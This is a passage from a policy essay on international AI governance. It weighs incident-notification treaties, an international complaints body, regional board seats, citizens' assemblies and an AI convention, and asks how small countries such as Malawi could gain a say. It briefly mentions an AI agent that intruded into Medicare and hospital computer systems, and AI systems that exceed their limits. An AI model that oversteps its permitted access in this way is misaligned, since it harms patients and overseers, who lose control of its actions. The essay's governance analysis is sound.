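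Small countries could pool their markets, for example through the African Union, though they would still need staff who can inspect a model. A cheaper option is to require that any model sold in the country has passed a European evaluation. Many medicines regulators rely on foreign approvals this way. The developer would have little reason to leave the market, because it would already have done the work. The evaluation might still miss local problems, such as poor medical advice in Chichewa.

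### A duty to notify affected states

Under a notification treaty, a developer would report a serious incident to its host state within a fixed time, and the host state would pass the report to every state whose systems were involved. Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* describes an Indian think tank's proposal for mandatory reporting within about 72 hours, covering AI-run cyberattacks, stolen model weights and systems that exceed their limits. That deadline, counted from OpenAI's write-up of the Medicare incident, would have given Australia notice nearly four weeks earlier than it received it.

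Nuclear law provides an encouraging precedent for AI. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 only after Swedish engineers detected the radiation two days later. By September, governments had adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others at once if a nuclear accident may affect them. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined. Each of them could cause an accident or be harmed by another state's, and the same is true of AI. The United States would presumably want to be told if a Chinese agent had entered an American hospital's computers.

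The two host states could block such a treaty, or weaken it by defining a serious incident so narrowly that an intrusion like the Medicare one did not count. They could also be slow. International health rules offer a partial solution. Since 2005 the World Health Organization has been able to act on reports from doctors, journalists and others, and ask the government concerned to confirm them. An AI body with this power could follow up a hospital's suspicion without waiting for the developer. But a government can still answer late or incompletely, as the delays of early 2020 showed.

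Recipients would need preparation too. The World Internet Conference team found that gaps were particularly evident in cross-border exchanges of risk information and in joint exercises. A yearly drill that sent a test warning to every country's health ministry would quickly show which ministries don't monitor their mailboxes.

### A complaints body open to individuals

A hospital or patient could complain to an international body, free of charge and in their own language. The body would obtain the developer's logs, investigate, and recommend a warning, a repair or compensation. To limit its caseload, it could require people to try the developer's own procedure first and take only cases that involve serious harm or affect many people.

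Since 2009, an Ombudsperson has heard requests from people who want to be removed from a UN Security Council sanctions list. Governments must freeze the assets of people on the list because of their suspected links to al-Qaeda. For years before that, they had no independent body to appeal to. If the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the removal takes effect after 60 days unless every member of the Council's sanctions committee agrees to keep the name or the matter goes to the full Council. The office has helped dozens of people get off the list. An AI complaints body's recommendations could likewise take effect unless governments agreed to overrule them.

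The Council created this procedure under legal pressure from Europe. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the EU measure applying the sanctions to Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he had had no fair chance to contest it. Without some kind of appeal, the sanctions would have been hard to maintain in Europe. An AI complaints body would probably need similar pressure behind it, perhaps from the EU making cooperation a condition of selling there. Otherwise, the United States could refuse to take part and developers could refuse to release their logs. Developers could also accept the body's authority by contract, which would not require a treaty but would bind only those that agreed to it.

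### Regional seats and a workstream on catastrophic risk

Regional seats would give exposed countries a say in decisions without putting 193 governments on one board. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has a 35-seat board. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's members elect the other 22 by region. Each country on the board has one vote, so the nuclear powers always have seats but can be outvoted. A similar board could approve testing standards for frontier AI.

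The United States and China might refuse to join an AI board that could outvote them. The United States accepted that risk with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in the 1950s, partly because the agency gave it a way to monitor other countries' nuclear programmes. An AI board that inspected Chinese laboratories might appeal to it for the same reason. It would be important to allocate seats well at the start, because the allocation could be hard to change later. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved a larger board with more African seats, but too few have ratified the change for it to take effect.

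An African seat might also go to Nigeria or South Africa every time, leaving Malawi little better off. Aneja and Gupta suggest permanent regional forums with the money and authority to shape the Dialogue's priorities, which would help smaller countries instruct whoever held their seat. Travel is a more basic obstacle, and the Dialogue currently relies on voluntary contributions to pay for it. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, propose a dedicated trust fund like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel.

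A workstream on catastrophic risk would be the easiest of these designs to set up. *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026) proposes a standing group within the Dialogue, with members from every region. The group could commission independent technical assessments, and governments and researchers from poorer countries would help define risk instead of accepting AI developers' definitions. A majority of the General Assembly could create the group over American objections.

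Governments of developing countries might also oppose a group on catastrophes, fearing that it would take money and attention from training regulators and building data centres. Bąk and colleagues want both the group and this capacity building, and the two overlap, since a country with no trained evaluators cannot contribute much to a debate about loss of control. A reserved workstream would at least keep catastrophic risks on the agenda when the co-chairs changed.

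They also point to the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine one another's human rights records every few years. Malawi can question the United States on the same terms as France. But a state under review can decline any recommendation, and in November 2025 the United States did not attend its review. A similar review of host states' AI rules would give small countries a regular hearing, but attendance would be voluntary.

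### Citizens' assemblies across countries

Governments hold the votes in all these designs. A citizens' assembly instead consists of people chosen by lot, who receive balanced information, have time to question experts, and report their conclusions.

Companies have run the largest experiments in public deliberation on AI. In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. Participants read briefing material, talked in small online groups and put questions to experts, and the researchers surveyed them before and after. By the end, most participants in each country thought AI's effect had been positive. Most would also let a chatbot seem human or use past conversations to improve its answers, as long as people knew it was doing so.

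These results suggest that ordinary people in different countries can discuss AI sensibly and often agree on conditions for its use. The results reveal very little about dangerous tests or releases, because Meta asked about how chatbots behave and the advice they give. The participants also came from large countries where Meta has many users. Whoever pays for an assembly usually chooses the question, so an assembly on frontier risk would need an independent sponsor.

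The 2021 Global Assembly on the climate crisis had a wider membership. Its organisers chose 100 places by population-weighted lottery, and local groups then recruited people there and helped with translation and internet access. The members produced a declaration for the UN climate summit in Glasgow, but no negotiator had to respond to it. A developer or government could likewise leave an AI assembly's recommendations unanswered. The simplest remedy is for the sponsor to get them to promise written replies beforehand.

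A lottery by population would also miss most small countries. Malawi has about 0.27% of the world's people, so an assembly of 100 would include a Malawian about one time in four. Organisers could give people in badly defended countries a higher chance of selection, as long as they disclosed this. Nobody outside a country could easily stop such an assembly, but an authoritarian government could keep its own citizens from taking part.

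### An international convention

On 18 November 2026, British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an international convention on AI. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), is mostly about domestic law and lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to stop unsafe development. According to SCL, a British association for technology law, the MPs want ministers to publish, within three months, objectives for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The objectives should cover access to models, safety assessments, incident reports and high-risk releases, along with an assessment of the options for a treaty.

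This is an early step, since the MPs have asked for an assessment of options, not a draft. They also say that ministers accountable to the British Parliament should decide which risks society accepts. Their list of those entitled to know who sets the limits and how to challenge them includes firms, the public and Parliament, but not people abroad.

A convention could correct this. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a discussion paper, proposes a short treaty with shared principles, followed by separate protocols on urgent problems. The principles would include a legitimate process for making decisions that affect everyone. States could sign a protocol on notification within a year or two while still arguing about limits on training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a stricter treaty, under which a network of safety institutes would audit any model trained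 with more than a set amount of computing power and could order a pause. That would give members a share in the most important decisions, though a country without an institute would depend on other countries' auditors.

The United States could block a convention most easily. Its president opposes global control of AI, and two thirds of the Senate would have to approve a treaty. Other countries could still go ahead without it, as they did with the 2003 convention on tobacco control, which the United States signed but never ratified. More than 180 parties have joined that convention. It requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests, and it has helped many of them restrict advertising and require health warnings, including on American brands.

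The tobacco precedent is weaker than it looks. Tobacco does most of its harm where people buy it, so each country can regulate its own shops. A frontier model can harm people in a country where nobody has sold it, and a treaty without the United States could not regulate a test in California. The treaty's members could still agree on common incident reports and joint conditions for selling models, which would give them some of the leverage that the EU has on its own.

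In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 10 November 2026), governments acknowledge that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. Malawi will have no seat of its own when Britain chairs the G20, but the African Union has been a full member since 2023. If African governments want any convention to include a right to be notified, they could ask the African Union to propose it before Britain settles the agenda.
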